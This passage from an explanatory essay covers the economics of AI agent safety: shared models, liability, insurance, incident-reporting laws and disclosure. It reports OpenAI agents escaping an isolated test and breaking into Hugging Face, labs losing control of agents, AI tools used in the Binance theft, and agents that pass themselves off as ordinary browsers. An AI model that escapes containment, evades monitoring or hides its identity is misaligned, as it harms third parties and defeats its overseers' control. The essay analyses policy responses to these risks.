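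The market for agents differs from this race because several builders can sell agents at the same time, and a failure at one company rarely ruins the others. Customers also pay for reliability, so some safety work helps a builder compete. The model fits better where customers can't see the safety work or don't benefit from it, such as when a builder protects strangers from a test that might go wrong. The model also suggests why a company might welcome a rule that binds its rivals too, since nobody could then get ahead by ignoring it.

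### Many firms, few models

Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they examined run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An outage, a price rise or an update that makes one of these models less safe could therefore affect many products at once.

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about one firm fails each year, and the others can cover its work or learn from its mistake. If all 100 firms use the same model and any serious fault affects all of them, they all fail together about once every 100 years. The average is still one failure a year, but customers of a failed firm can no longer switch to one that is still working.

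No single firm has much reason to choose a less popular model just to make the whole group safer, so this is an externality too. Concentration does have advantages, since evaluators can focus on a few models and one repair can fix hundreds of products. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different companies, which helps in an outage if customers have already tested the alternative.

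### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stood to gain from the test, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed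 cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened its controls and published detailed reports. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't. But even if many companies share the problem, each may have been able to reduce it. OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

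One of the state's two claims is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In terms of the insurance example, the state is asking the court to consider the total cost instead of the insurer's own.

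The fines alone may be too small to change OpenAI's behavior. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the two would owe a total of $400,000, an amount OpenAI took in about every five minutes in the third quarter. They would owe far more if the court counted each misled user as a separate violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its testing could matter more than the money because it might delay new models.

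### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attack took months, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). The hackers posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and tricked an employee into infecting his work computer. They used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices, and carried out the theft nine days later. The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejects the accusation.

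Binance's report presents the AI tool as important to the attack, but Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the hackers needed no AI for the rest. Segal has a good case, since fake interviews and infected files are old tricks. The FBI had also blamed North Korean hackers for a theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Still, the tool helped the hackers get from one employee's computer to two others, though nobody outside Binance can tell how long that would have taken without it.

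Binance has accepted the loss. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that the exchange set aside over $6.34 billion of its own funds and promised that users would not pay for the theft, although they couldn't withdraw cryptocurrency for several days. By 3 November it had replaced 98% of the affected assets. Binance had a strong financial reason to protect its AI tool, but the hackers still got through. A company that expects to pay for a failure will try harder to prevent it, but it can misjudge the danger, as Knight Capital did when its own money was at risk.

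### Liability

Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, which brings the firm's costs closer to the total cost. Even partial liability can work. In the insurance example, the employee becomes the insurer's cheapest option once the insurer bears just over 10% of the damage, up from 5%. A court or regulator that made appeals a little easier to win could be enough.

A firm held to a negligence standard pays for harm only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. Strict liability makes it pay however careful it was, which also gives it a reason to delegate fewer dangerous tasks. Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI includes both kinds of claim, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, though it concerns conversations with ChatGPT, not agents.

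In the European Union, a revised directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can seek compensation for injuries, damaged property or lost private data caused by a defective product, without proving that its maker was careless. But the directive doesn't cover a customer who loses only money because an agent refused her claim, or a company in Hugging Face's position.

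Liability has little effect on criminals, foreign governments or firms with too little money to pay. It also works badly when nobody can tell whose fault the harm was. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. The platform can't foresee everything the customer will do with the agent, and the customer can't inspect the model. A victim may have to sue both, and each can blame the other.

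Opponents of liability worry that it will keep useful agents off the market, and it can if courts treat agents more harshly than people. Suppose an agent gets 2% of large claims wrong and the insurer reviews its work, for a total cost, including damage from mistakes, of about $250 per claim. An employee gets 3% wrong and nobody notices, which brings the same total to $800. If the insurer must pay for all the damage from the agent's mistakes but only 5% of the damage from the employee's, the employee costs it $230 per claim. The insurer will keep the employee, and customers will be much worse off. Courts can prevent this by applying the same standard to both.

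### Insurance and its exclusions

A firm that could be liable for an agent's mistakes may buy insurance against them, which gives the insurer its own reason to demand care. In the example with an employee who never makes mistakes, an insurer that covered all the damage would expect to lose $2,000 per claim from an unreviewed agent and $600 from a reviewed one. It could therefore offer a discount of up to $1,400 per claim for review, many times what the review costs.

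An insurance discount for firms that review their agents' work is effective only if the insurer can confirm that the review happens. If every firm pays the same premium, insurance can make firms less careful, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes.

Some insurance policies now exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers especially fear many claims arriving at once, which can happen when many firms share a model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could handle one loss of $400 or $500 million, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake.

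When insurance excludes an agent's failures, a rich firm has to pay for its own mistakes, which encourages it to be careful. A poor firm may go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing. Exclusions can also slow useful adoption, because many customers won't sign a contract with an uninsured supplier. Where cover is available, insurers may charge too much because they have only a short record of claims to work from. Small firms are likely to suffer most, since large ones can set aside their own money to cover losses.

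### Audits and incident reports

A developer has less to fear from a failure that nobody hears about, so several new laws require the largest developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. Illinois's annual audits may reveal other failures. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

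In California, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody might not qualify. The European code is stricter here because it explicitly covers cyberattacks.

These rules mostly affect AI labs. The insurer in the example develops no models, so the American laws don't require it to tell anyone that its agent gets one claim in ten wrong. The AI Act imposes duties on firms that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and assessing credit, but it doesn't cover most of the work that firms delegate to agents.

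Reporting and audits take up staff time and can delay a release. The American laws limit this burden by placing their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer at that threshold, but 20% for a start-up that earns $10 million. The threshold protects small developers from that cost, but it also exempts a small company whose agent does a lot of damage.

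Voluntary promises are easier to make than binding ones, but less effective. KPBS reports that major AI companies signed a non-binding agreement, organised by the White House, to develop AI responsibly. In the model of the race, a team that expected its rival to break such a promise would have as much reason to cut safety as before.

### Information for buyers and strangers

Buyers could reward careful builders if they could identify them. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each of the 30 agents, such as test results and protective measures, and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. They found no information on testing by outsiders for 23 agents, and only four of the 30 had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. They found less information for the platforms on which businesses build agents than for chat applications.

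The index describes the situation at the end of 2025, and some builders probably test more than they publish. But a buyer can't compare results that a builder keeps private. Publishing them would help most when the buyer bears the cost of a failure. An insurer that pays for 5% of the damage has little reason to read a safety report, so disclosure works better alongside liability.

Builders object that detailed reports take time to write and can help attackers find an agent's weaknesses. They could give the sensitive parts to an auditor and publish the rest. If publication is required, builders could also comply by writing long documents with very little useful information for buyers, especially if each builder chooses its own tests.

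People who never bought an agent need to know when they are dealing with one and whose it is. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI, and six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. Someone harmed by such an agent may not know that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was, and so may be unable to complain to its builder or sue.

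OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index to attach a digital signature to its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. However, a website that can recognise an agent can also block it more easily, even if the agent is doing something harmless for its user. A builder that identifies its agents may therefore lose customers to one that disguises them, unless both have to follow the same rule.
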